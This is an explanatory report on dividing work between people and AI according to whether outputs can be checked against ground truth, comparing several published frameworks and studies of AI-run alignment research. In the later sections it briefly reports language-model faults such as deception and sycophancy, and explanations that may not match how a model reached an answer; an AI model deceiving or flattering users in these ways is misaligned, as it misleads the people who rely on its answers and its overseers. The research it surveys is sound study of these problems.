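# Allocating tasks between humans and AI according to whether outputs can be checked against ground truth

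## What is ground truth, and what does the allocation rule say?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide which parts of a job to give to the software and which to leave with people. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has made this choice harder because a single system, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can draft a speech, classify a complaint and estimate next month's sales. Some guidance on using AI divides the work according to whether answers can be checked against the facts. A person makes the judgement if the facts can show an answer to be right or wrong, and AI does the work if they can't. This allocation rule depends heavily on what counts as a fact to check against.

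Ground truth is the fact or agreed standard against which someone can mark an output right or wrong. According to *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), the term has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, where it meant measurements taken on the ground as opposed to readings of a distant image. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2023) defines it in general as information that objective, empirical evidence shows to be true. AI developers use the term more narrowly, for the labels in the data they use to train a system and later score it. The 2023 article gives the example of a system that learns to pick job applicants using past records, each labelled "good candidate" or "not a good candidate". Each label is somebody's opinion, but developers treat it as the correct answer.

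Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can compare an output with ground truth. It comes in degrees, and five cases cover most of the range.

### From the dictionary to matters of taste

Sometimes an AI's output can be checked against an answer already on record, as when a reader looks up a chatbot's definition of "ephemeral" in a dictionary. Some technical work is nearly as easy to check. Mathematicians run AI-written proofs through Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, and programmers run AI-written code against unit tests, which automatically check whether each small piece of the code works. The economist Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that other knowledge workers will start doing the same.

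The facts in an essay can also be checked, but this takes work. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Checking one date takes a minute, but checking forty claims about trade policy might take a day, so a busy reader will check only a few and hope the rest are right.

A forecast cannot be checked until the date it refers to. Checking some answers takes a study as well as time. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on a general population. By then, many people may have acted on the advice.

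A fourth case is an untested idea that an expert has rated. The rating is a proxy for the outcome that matters, which is whether the idea would work. Proxies are easy to collect but can be wrong. They are often the only measure available, because an idea has no outcome to check until someone tries it.

Matters of taste have no ground truth. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025), which classifies work that people and AI share, mentions suggestions for things to do in a new city, which may depend on the visitor's preferences. No fact ranks the museum above a walk by the river. Whether a question has a ground truth can depend on its wording, though. "Which poster is more beautiful?" has no right answer, but a week's trial would show which poster more students click on.

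How easily an output can be checked doesn't determine how much a mistake would matter. A crossword answer and a dose of medicine are both easy to look up, but a wrong dose can kill. The choice of a career is as hard to check as the choice of a screen background, but it matters far more. In *Beware of botshit*, Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer (2024) therefore separate the verifiability of a chatbot's answer from the importance of its being true.

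### Who makes the ground truth?

A hospital study shows how easily a task can move from one of the five cases to another. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital, following 23 managers with medical training as they decided whether to adopt AI tools. The researchers sat in on 31 meetings and followed five tools from first interest to final decision. One tool outlined brain tumours on scans, one estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, two checked for breast cancer (on mammograms and on ultrasound), and one sorted chest X-rays so that urgent patients came first.

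Developers reported high accuracy for all five tools, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the labels. The bone-age tool scored 0.989, and the mammogram tool scored 0.93, which was 0.11 better than radiologists. When the managers ran their own pilots, they were disappointed by every tool. For example, the brain tool's outline included half the scalp.

The managers looked for the cause in the labels. The experts who read mammograms for the developers' study had worked without the patients' earlier images. The developers withheld these so that the experts and the AI would have the same evidence, but a radiologist who skipped them in daily practice would be committing malpractice. The hospital's own labels were little better. For bone age, the label was the average of two radiologists' estimates, and one manager admitted to having no idea how good the experts were. Another asked of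 the standard reading, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!"

A lump either is or isn't cancer, and a biopsy can show which. Following the patient can too, but one manager noted that a missed cancer takes at least a year to become apparent. Biopsies and long-term records are expensive and often unavailable, so to save time and money the breast pilots used one radiologist's opinion as ground truth in most cases, as a proxy for the fact. Sometimes the fact is never known, because if a patient never returns, the doctor cannot tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one that the patient happened to survive. The outline of a brain tumour is even harder to check, since radiologists have several accepted ways of drawing it, the results differ, and further tests do little to help choose between them.

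The managers' decisions depended as much on the consequences of mistakes as on verifiability. They remained unsure about the two breast tools, whose task had the firmest ground truth in principle. They went ahead with the chest tool, although its ground truth was only the consensus of two radiologists. A false alarm from it would merely move a patient up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every image. They also went ahead with the brain and bone-age tools, partly because the existing methods were so poor that the managers thought they had little to lose.

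The study covered one hospital, and the tools were image classifiers from 2019, which are very different from today's language models. It cannot show how often expert labels mislead, or how much of the disappointing results came from the labels and how much from using the tools on unfamiliar scans. It does show that a tool can score high accuracy against labels that the experts themselves would not defend.

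Högberg and colleagues go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction. They describe a project in which researchers trained a system to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain. It was right 74% of the time. When the researchers merged the 14 types into 5 coarser ones and trained a new classifier, accuracy rose to 92%, although the terrain itself was the same. Which set of labels is better depends on the use. Someone choosing a landing site for a rover, for example, may need the distinctions that the merger removed.

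The point is sound, but "every" hides differences that matter when dividing up work. People made the dictionary too, and they readily use it to mark a definition wrong. To apply the allocation rule, it is more useful to ask how far competent people agree on the standard before they see the output. They agree almost completely about spelling, fairly well about whether a biopsy shows cancer, and much less about where a tumour's edge lies.

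### The two halves of the rule

Under the allocation rule, AI takes generative tasks, which produce open-ended content such as ideas, drafts, designs or scenarios, because nobody can mark that content wrong. Humans keep judgement tasks, which require a choice, classification, estimate or verdict, because facts can show whether a judgement is right. For example, someone following the rule would ask a chatbot for thirty slogans but check the sales figures themselves.

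The allocation rule resembles two older ideas. The first comes from a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts, who in 1951, writing about air-traffic control, listed what humans and machines each do better. They gave machines speed and power, routine work, computation, short-term storage and doing many things at once. They gave people the detection of faint signals, pattern recognition, long-term memory, reasoning from examples to principles, improvisation and judgement. They also warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. The allocation rule moves improvisation to AI and leaves judgement with people. It also uses a different test, since Fitts's group asked who performs a task better and the rule asks whether anyone can check the result. The second idea is the philosophical distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. Reichenbach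 gave it those names in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), where he contrasted the way a thinker finds a theorem with the way he presents it to the public, though Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* that the idea itself was older. Philosophers mostly read it as the difference between conceiving a hypothesis and testing it, although Reichenbach's own version was more complicated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. Many of them also held that no rules govern how an idea is conceived, which is close to the thought behind giving AI the work that nobody can mark wrong. But the distinction describes two ways of looking at the same hypothesis, so it can't be used to sort tasks into two groups. For example, a mathematician may reach a theorem by a hunch that follows no rules, and others can still check the proof line by line.

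### Four cells, of which the rule covers two

The allocation rule conflates whether a task asks for content or a verdict with whether anyone can check the result. These distinctions are separate, and combining them gives four kinds of task. The rule doesn't cover proofs, for example, which are open-ended content that someone can mark wrong.

A small team developing a product for university students might have to come up with product ideas, write the code for an order page, check the facts in a short market summary, and choose which idea to fund.

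| | Someone can check the result | Nobody can check the result directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Generative task** | Writing the code for the order page (the rule gives no answer) | Listing product ideas (the rule gives this to AI) |
| **Judgement task** | Checking the facts in the market summary (the rule gives this to humans) | Choosing which idea to fund (the rule gives no answer) |

The rule fits the list of ideas well, because no idea on it is false and a bad one takes the team only a few seconds to read. But the label "uncheckable" needs some care. Doshi and Moore count ideas for an innovation as a well-defined output, unlike tips for a weekend away, because people can measure how novel and useful the ideas are. Before anyone has built anything, such measurements are mostly ratings, which are proxies, so the team can score its list on the day it gets it without knowing which ideas would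 sell.

The market summary is the other task that is easy to place. It gives the number of students in the city and the price of a rival product, and each figure is either right or wrong. Under the rule, a team member looks them up, even if an AI system could do it faster.

The rule is hard to apply to the order page. Writing code is generation, which the rule assigns to AI on the grounds that nobody can mark the result wrong, but code that fails to take an order correctly is wrong. A supporter could revise the rule to give AI all generation, which would assign the page to AI, or to keep everything checkable for people, which would assign it to a person. Code can also pass its tests and still be wrong. Doshi and Moore describe an AI system that writes a program to run an economic model. The program may run without errors and still rest on wrong assumptions about how the market works, so somebody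 has to read the assumptions as well as the output. On the team's page, a test can confirm that the student discount comes off the price, but if the programmer, human or AI, misunderstood the discount and the test contains the same misunderstanding, the test will not catch the mistake.

The rule keeps for people only the judgements that facts can settle, and facts can settle very little about which idea to fund. If the team picks one idea out of twenty, it will learn how that one sells but not how the other nineteen would have done, so it might pick a modest success and never find out that it passed over a much bigger one. Most people would probably still want a human to make this choice, but they would need a reason other than the rule, perhaps that the team has to answer for the money.

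The cells are broad, and tasks within one cell can differ widely. *The Task Space*, a framework for research on teams, gives the example of a crossword and an algebraic equation, which both have correct answers but call for different skills. The market summary and a forecast of the product's first-term sales are both checkable judgements, but the team can check the summary in an afternoon and must wait a term to check the forecast. Other tasks fall into more than one cell. If AI drafts the product description, the tone is a matter of taste and the stated battery life is a fact, so the team has to split the job in two before applying the rule.

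## Which published frameworks sort tasks by whether outputs can be checked?

Five published frameworks resemble the allocation rule closely enough to compare. In three, the user considers whether someone can check the AI's output or needs to. The other two sort tasks mainly by how serious a mistake would be. The authors argue from experience and earlier research, and none reports testing whether people who follow the framework get better results.

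### A flowchart for early ChatGPT users

In January 2023, the lawyer Aleksandr Tiulkanov drew a flowchart to help people decide whether ChatGPT was safe to use for a given task. UNESCO reprinted it in a guide for universities. Emma Sabzalieva and Arianna Valentini wrote the guide, which came out that April, according to University College Dublin's *UNESCO Quick Start Guide*.

The user first decides whether it matters if the output is true. If it doesn't, the chart's verdict is "safe". If it does, the user needs the expertise to verify the output, and without it the verdict is "unsafe". A user with the expertise must also be able and willing to take full legal and moral responsibility for any inaccuracy they miss. Those who accept that responsibility may use ChatGPT, but the version that Capilano University reprints requires them to verify every word and sentence.

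Under this scheme, verifiability depends on the person as well as the task. A pharmacist can quickly check a chatbot's answer about two drugs, but a patient may not be able to tell whether it is right. The chart doesn't consider how long checking takes, and permission to use ChatGPT is of little use when checking takes longer than writing, as it can with Wei's essays. A French adaptation, Université Laval's *Est-ce que je peux utiliser un robot conversationnel?*, drops the requirement for word-by-word checking and ends with permission to use a chatbot.

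The computer scientist Peter Purgathofer objected that the opening question treats every output as either true or false. His counterexample was a song that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Nick Cave, which Cave hated but which isn't false. Someone who wants a song can still sensibly answer that truth doesn't matter, which weakens the objection. But the "no" branch also includes statements that are easy to check and harmless if wrong, such as a guess at how many people will come to a picnic, which anyone can check by counting the guests on the day. The song and the guess get the same verdict, so that verdict can't be based on a lack of ground truth.

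Purgathofer also complained that "safe" ignores what companies do with the information people type in. Royal Roads University reprints the chart but warns its students that it doesn't cover all the risks.

### Four modes of chatbot work

Hannigan and colleagues borrow from risk management, where people rate a hazard by how much damage it would do and how easily someone would detect it. They sort chatbot tasks by how important it is that the answer is true and how easy it is to verify. The combinations give four modes of work, each with its own main risk.

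Idea generation belongs to the augmented mode, which covers tasks where answers are hard to verify and their truth is unimportant. The user treats the output as a starting point to sift, question and edit. One example is asking what airport security teams could learn from casinos. A silly answer does little harm, because people will rework the ideas before anyone spends money on them. The main risk, called ignorance, is that users overlook what is harmful or useful in the output. Some dismiss a good suggestion because it came from a chatbot, so the paper proposes hiding the source.

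If an answer is hard to verify but its truth is crucial, the task belongs in the authenticated mode. An example is a company planning a large investment in an industry about which it has little reliable information. The chatbot can inform the decision, but users have to scrutinise its answers, estimate the uncertainty and adjust their commitment as facts emerge. The risk is miscalibration, which means trusting the chatbot too much or too little. The paper suggests tracking how often the chatbot's answers prove right, as good forecasters do with their own predictions. That should help with monthly sales forecasts, but a company that makes one such investment in ten years will have no earlier results to check.

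The automated mode covers answers that are crucial and easy to verify. Despite its name, it includes a human check, so a chatbot might analyse loan applications but a trained banker approves them. The risk is routinisation, where the banker gets used to approving and stops paying attention. The suggested remedy is to do some of the work by hand from time to time. The autonomous mode covers answers that are easy to verify and unimportant, and it is the only mode in which the chatbot works largely alone. The chatbot might answer routine customer enquiries and pass the difficult ones to a person. The risk is black boxing, where users don't understand how the tool works and so don't know its limits.

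The authors accept that the modes overlap. A bigger problem is that neither question covers how likely the chatbot is to be wrong, which risk managers usually rate as well. A chatbot that errs once in a thousand answers would get the same treatment as one that errs once in ten.

### Auditing the process, the output or both

Doshi and Moore's Task Audit Matrix sorts tasks into four cells by whether the output needs checking and whether the process behind it does. An open exchange, such as casual conversation, needs neither check. A verifiable application needs a check of the output only. For example, someone who asks AI for help with a piece of writing has to evaluate the ideas but needn't know how the system arrived at them. A process exploration needs a check of the process only. A student learning to negotiate from an AI adviser has to understand why the adviser takes a position, but the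 position itself may not need checking, or may be impossible to check. An expert application, such as data analysis, needs both checks, because the final figure alone doesn't show whether the calculation was sound.

The allocation rule omits checks on how an answer was produced, which can be useful when the answer itself can't be checked. For example, a careful reader can see that a ten-year forecast uses the wrong interest rate, even though nobody can know today whether the forecast is right. Such checks are less useful for a language model, because its written explanation may not match how it produced the answer.

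Ideas are hard to place in the matrix. Doshi and Moore put ideas for a writing task under verifiable application, but they also say that the AI ideas people used to write stories in an experiment needed no verification. Both descriptions make sense if "checking" can mean either deciding whether an idea is good, which a writer has to do, or finding out whether it is true, which a writer doesn't have to do.

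Business advice needs more checking than story ideas. Doshi and Moore compare the story experiment with one in which AI advised entrepreneurs, who had to work out whether the advice was sound. The story ideas helped the least creative writers most, while the advice mainly benefited the entrepreneurs who were already doing best. Doshi and Moore suggest that the need to check the advice may explain the difference, since stronger entrepreneurs were better able to judge it. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and AI set-up.

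### Sorting by the cost of errors

In *The Gen AI Playbook for Organizations*, Anand and Wu (2025) sort tasks by how serious an error would be and whether the work requires explicit or tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that someone can record and process, such as a refund policy. Tacit knowledge is the judgement, empathy and intuition people gain from experience. The article won Harvard Business Review's annual prize for its best article (Harvard University, *‘The Gen AI Playbook for Organizations’ wins 2025 HBR Prize*).

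Anand and Wu sort tasks into four zones by how much harm errors do and whether the work relies on explicit or tacit knowledge. In the no regrets zone, errors do little harm and explicit knowledge is enough, so they advise companies to use AI straight away, for instance to approve small expense claims. In the quality control zone, the knowledge is still explicit but errors do more harm, so AI drafts the contract or code and a professional checks it. The human-first zone combines harmful errors with tacit knowledge, as in hiring executives and setting strategy. AI may suggest interview questions or summarise market data, but people decide. The creative catalyst zone covers work such as slogans and product designs, which relies on tacit knowledge but where errors do little harm. AI might produce 20 taglines for a creative team to choose from and refine.

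Anand and Wu's case for the creative catalyst zone comes closer to the reasoning behind the allocation rule than anything else in the five frameworks. They write that mistakes are tolerable because quality is subjective, and that no slogan is definitively the best. This doesn't explain why they put the choice of a chief executive in the human-first zone, since no candidate is definitively the best either. Only their other point, that errors in creative work do little damage, explains why the two tasks are in different zones.

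The type of knowledge a task requires also doesn't reliably show whether its output can be checked. An experienced salesperson may be unable to explain how she knows that a customer will buy, but whether the customer buys will show if she was right.

The harm from an error can also be hard to judge. Anand and Wu first list assigning hospital beds among tasks where mistakes carry limited risk, but then put it in the quality control zone, with clinical staff making the final decision. They treat screening résumés as low-risk because overlooking a marginal candidate does the employer little harm, though it may harm the candidate more.

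*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) sorts tasks by risk, meaning the consequences of errors, and by complexity, meaning how demanding and ambiguous the task is. It considers verifiability only indirectly, through ambiguity. AI handles simple, low-risk tasks alone, such as approving routine requests for time off. Brainstorming is complex but low-risk, so people and AI work on it as partners. A marketing strategy is complex and carries intermediate risk, so AI proposes options and people decide. For complex, high-risk work such as medical diagnosis, people lead and AI takes an adversarial role, challenging their assumptions and offering counterarguments. The framework also allows for preferences, since parents may want to read a bedtime story themselves even if AI could do it.

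Their treatment of intermediate risk is less convincing. They recommend AI as an assistant for intermediate-risk work in general, yet they cite healthcare research which found that doctors should sometimes avoid AI altogether for intermediate-risk patients, whose cases are the most uncertain. The medical finding is weak evidence about office work either way, because a patient's risk profile differs from the consequences of a mistake in a marketing plan.

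### The product team's tasks in each framework

The small team developing a product for university students has four tasks to allocate. None of the authors discusses such a team, so the table applies their definitions and closest examples. It assumes that a wrong figure or a faulty order page would cost the team some money, that a bad funding choice could ruin it, and that one member can program.

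| | Listing product ideas | Writing the code for the order page | Checking the facts in the market summary | Choosing which idea to fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allocation rule** | AI | No answer | Humans | No answer |
| **Tiulkanov's flowchart** | Safe | Possible, if the programmer verifies every line | Possible, if someone verifies every figure | Unsafe |
| **Hannigan and colleagues** | Augmented: people sift and rework the ideas | Outside the framework's scope, but closest to automated | Automated: AI does the routine work and a person approves it | Authenticated: AI informs the choice and people scrutinise its answers |
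| **Doshi and Moore** | Verifiable application: people evaluate the ideas | Expert application: people check the code and what it does | Verifiable application: people check the figures | Expert application: people examine the reasoning and the choice |
| **Anand and Wu** | Creative catalyst: AI offers many ideas and people select | Quality control: AI drafts and the programmer checks | Quality control: AI drafts and a person checks | Human-first: people decide with some help from AI |
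| **Afroogh and colleagues** | AI and people work as partners | AI assists and people oversee it | AI assists and people oversee it | People lead and AI criticises |

AI can list the ideas in all five frameworks. In four of them, people then evaluate or develop the ideas, while the fifth, the flowchart, ends at "safe".

The allocation rule and the five frameworks conflict most clearly on the market summary. The rule gives the job to a person because the figures can be checked, while the frameworks allow AI to do it for the same reason, since a person can check its work. Using AI saves almost no work on a summary with two figures, because checking a figure means looking it up again. It could save more with two hundred figures if the team checked only those that AI flagged as not matching their sources, but the team would then miss any error that AI missed. A larger job can also fall into a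 different category. Hannigan and colleagues class a full competitor analysis as difficult to verify, which would move it to the authenticated mode if the team relied on it.

The frameworks mostly agree that AI can write the code for the order page if someone checks it. Hannigan and colleagues exclude programming from their framework, so "automated" is an extrapolation from their two questions. Doshi and Moore's matrix requires the most checking, because the programmer would have to read the code as well as test the page.

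The flowchart is the strictest framework on the funding choice. Its verdict is "unsafe" because nobody on the team can verify which idea will sell. The other frameworks let AI help as long as people decide, which seems more sensible. If AI points out that the budget for one idea leaves out delivery costs, the team can check that even though it can't check the overall choice. Doshi and Moore's matrix fits this task badly because it has no cell for an output that needs an audit but can't be audited.

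### Why the safe cell is safe

The flowchart classes the list of product ideas as safe because, although the list is hard to check, errors in it are harmless. If the team instead asks for a five-year sales forecast and stakes its savings on it, the output is still hard to check, but errors could do serious harm. The flowchart then classes the task as unsafe, and in the scheme of Hannigan and colleagues it moves from augmented to authenticated, the mode for which they recommend the most critical thinking.

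If the output stays harmless but becomes easy to check, like a reply to a customer asking about opening hours, the flowchart still leads to "safe", because the user never reaches the question about verification. Hannigan and colleagues would now give AI more freedom and let it answer on its own.

In both schemes, the safe category is safe because the stakes are low, and being hard to check is never a reason to use AI. High-stakes work that is hard to check gets the strictest treatment. The allocation rule simplifies these schemes. It keeps the advice about brainstorming but gives the wrong reason for it, and it leaves out that AI may be used for checkable work that a person reviews.

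The simplification does little harm when tasks with no right answer also have low stakes, as they often do. People ask for thirty slogans and throw away most of them, so a bad one rarely gets far. The simplification fails for work such as long-range planning. Hannigan and colleagues describe scenario planning as partly fiction, which nobody can verify, yet a company may build a factory because of a scenario. If a person still decides whether to build, the safety comes from that person's review rather than from the rule, and it depends on whether they can recognise a bad scenario.

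### Guidance that comes close to the rule

None of the five frameworks states the allocation rule outright. The University of Regensburg's *The responsible Use of Generative AI*, which builds on the UNESCO flowchart, comes closest. It says that people can use AI "uncritically" to support creative work and generate ideas, but that AI is unsuitable where nobody independently checks the results, for example in automatic grading or automated decisions on applications and scholarships.

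This resembles the allocation rule, but the university's reason is that people will develop the drafts further, so errors have no serious consequences. Its examples of uncritical use include first translations and spelling corrections, and a competent reader can tell when these are wrong. It also allows AI to summarise articles, analyse data and simplify code for users who can check the results and take responsibility for them. Under the allocation rule, people would keep any of this work that requires a checkable judgement.

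Other guidance overlaps with parts of the rule. The business school IMD recommends generative AI for "creative and exploratory" tasks. According to Cooley's *15 Types of Tasks Where AI Can Be Most Useful*, the management professor Ethan Mollick recommends AI for work that needs a variety of answers from which the user will select the best. In One Useful Thing's *15 times to use AI and 5 not to*, he advises against using it where very high accuracy is required, because AI's errors are plausible and people stop looking for them. This advice again concerns how serious mistakes would be.

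ServiceNow's *Can we ever trust Generative AI?* reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find language models useful for three kinds of task: those where users can easily double-check the result, those where its truth is irrelevant, and those, such as translation, where part of the training data can serve as a source of truth. This list supports giving brainstorming to AI but contradicts keeping checkable work for people.

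*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) estimates which jobs AI can learn partly by rating each task on a scale from deterministic verification to contested professional judgement. Cho and Sun's *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sorts individual outputs instead of whole tasks. It studies systems in which AI writes an answer and revises it over several rounds, with a verifier scoring the answer. Before the system goes into use, human experts mark a sample of answers, and these marks determine the minimum score an answer needs to go out without human review.

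Cho and Sun tested this on questions about financial data, allowing at most 5% of the released answers to be wrong. As the experts marked more answers, the share that the system could release without review rose from 2.5% to about 24%, leaving people to handle the rest. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler methods that released answers after consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of the questions. The method they tested depends on experts who can tell a right answer from a wrong one, so it suits the checkable work that the allocation rule keeps for humans.

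## Should AI take the work that can be checked or the work that cannot?

None of the five frameworks defends the allocation rule itself, but a supporter could offer four arguments for it. Each has a weakness, and one supports the opposite rule just as well.

### Four arguments for the allocation rule

Several of the frameworks suggest that bad ideas do no harm. This assumes that an idea has no effect until someone acts on it, that people can tell bad ideas from good ones, and that discarding an idea takes almost no effort. If all three assumptions hold, AI can be useful even when most of its ideas are bad, since a team that asks for thirty slogans needs only one good one.

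People can't always tell the bad ideas from the good ones, though. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a Claude model. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs, which took about 90 hours of their time according to the study's schedule. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce.

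Researchers agreed much more often when the difference in quality was large. If a researcher had discussed two proposals, felt strongly confident and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale, others agreed 83% of the time, although that figure comes from only 19 comparisons. All the proposals also came from one model, so they were probably more alike than proposals from several sources would be. The argument therefore works for throwing out obviously bad ideas, but less well for picking the best of several plausible ones, which is the harder part of using a long list.

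Another argument is that a person has to give the verdict because someone must be responsible if it is wrong. A wrong diagnosis or an unfounded accusation of cheating can injure someone, who should be able to demand an explanation and a remedy from whoever gave the verdict. An AI system can't pay compensation or lose a licence.

But these premises require only that a person is accountable for the verdict, and people are often accountable for work they didn't do. An engineer who signs off a bridge design has rarely done every calculation. Accountability also matters at least as much when facts can't settle the question. An employee who loses a bonus over a wrong sales figure can prove the figure wrong, but one who misses a promotion can only challenge the manager's reasons. The argument therefore supports having a person sign off important decisions whether or not they can be checked against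 facts, and the signature is worth little unless that person has the time and skill to review the work.

Supporters of giving AI the open-ended work point out that developers train language models on far more text than one person could read in a lifetime. They assume that wide-ranging text leads to varied ideas, and that open-ended work benefits from variety.

A model can learn from a wide range of text and still produce the same few ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce known faults in small language models. For sycophancy, the tendency to give in to whatever the user believes, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents could see one another's results and were trying to raise a score, so they had good reason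 to copy what worked.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the study compared the models with whole research communities. A model could fall short of a whole field and still suggest something that one researcher in it would have missed.

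Users can also push AI for variety. When Chen and colleagues rejected every method that an AI judge rated too conventional, the novelty score of the winning method for addressing sycophancy rose from 39 to 64. The human researchers' ideas for the same problem scored 36.

The remaining argument for leaving checkable work to people is that they learn from it. People get better at a judgement when they find out whether they were right, which they can do only if the judgement can be checked. If AI takes over these judgements, people lose the practice, and with it the skill they need to supervise AI. However, people can practise on a sample of cases without doing all of them. Feedback on whether a judgement was right can also train AI, which can go through far more cases in a day than a person sees in a career.

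### Why AI improves fastest at checkable work

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Without rewards, there is no way to tell which attempts to encourage. A program can score an attempt at a maths problem with a known answer in a fraction of a second, but it might take twenty years to score a career plan.

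In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into what he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task suits training to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
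- Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions from worse to better, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's example of a task that meets all five conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by guessing and checking, tackled problems like it. A program can measure each proposed arrangement immediately, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Slogans fail the first condition. A company could agree to judge them by click rates, but each check would take days and the result would depend on who saw the advert that week.

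Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, made a similar case in November 2025. He argues that the key factor is how far an AI can "practice" a task. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the AI can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning an automated process can score each attempt. Wei's list doesn't include the first condition, which many business decisions fail to meet. A small team can't spend its savings on one product, see how it sells, and then get the money back to try again.

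Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones meet his first four conditions. He adds that a benchmark would struggle to become popular without meeting them. That leaves few results from hard-to-verify tasks to compare, so the evidence doesn't show how much more slowly AI improves at them.

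Verifier's law describes training and doesn't by itself settle who should do which work. For AI safety research, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends giving AI "number-go-up tasks", whose result is a number that is easy to verify. People would still decide which numbers are worth raising, interpret surprising results and work out what threats to prepare for. frmsaul thinks even an untrusted AI system could do number-go-up tasks, because anyone can measure how well they went. The case for giving AI checkable work is therefore that AI tends to be good at it and that people can catch its mistakes.

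### Results with and without a score

The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how well AI can do when every attempt gets a score. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and unsupported claims, for which public benchmarks existed. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and received a score. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

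For seven of the faults, the study also collected ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

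The comparison gives the agents an advantage. Their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which probably scored well by luck, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. Still, a scored task makes it possible to try 150 methods and keep the best, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

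Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which nine agents spent 800 hours in total on one research problem. Their best method scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on ground-truth labels. The work cost about $18,000.

AI did much worse at choosing between research proposals, where no such score exists. Baig and colleagues used their researchers' scores to form 92 pairs of proposals, in each of which one researcher confidently preferred one proposal. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. No other model did clearly better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

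They estimate that experienced researchers would manage 77%. To get this figure, they compared one researcher's preference in each pair of proposals with other researchers' scores. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher, then counted how often the preferred proposal had the higher score. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

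Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it, despite instructions not to.

Each model's margin of error is wide, at about ten percentage points either way. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers could at least discuss their scores. The test also measures agreement with experts, which is only a proxy for whether the research would succeed.

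AI does better at research judgements when the outcome determines the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed problems in AI development, let them choose which experiments to run, and scored them on how much computing they needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 was not in the TASTE test, so part of the difference between the two tests' results may come from the model rather than the task.

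Deciding which experiment to run is a judgement, just as choosing a proposal is. These results suggest that whether a task has a measurable outcome predicts AI's success better than whether it requires ideas or judgement. Similarly, Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

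However, high test scores don't guarantee good work in an office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

### Answer keys, tests and rubrics

People can often make a task checkable by preparing for it. Wei points out that a competition maths problem takes a moment to mark with an answer key, and that a programmer with thorough tests can quickly check any new version of a program.

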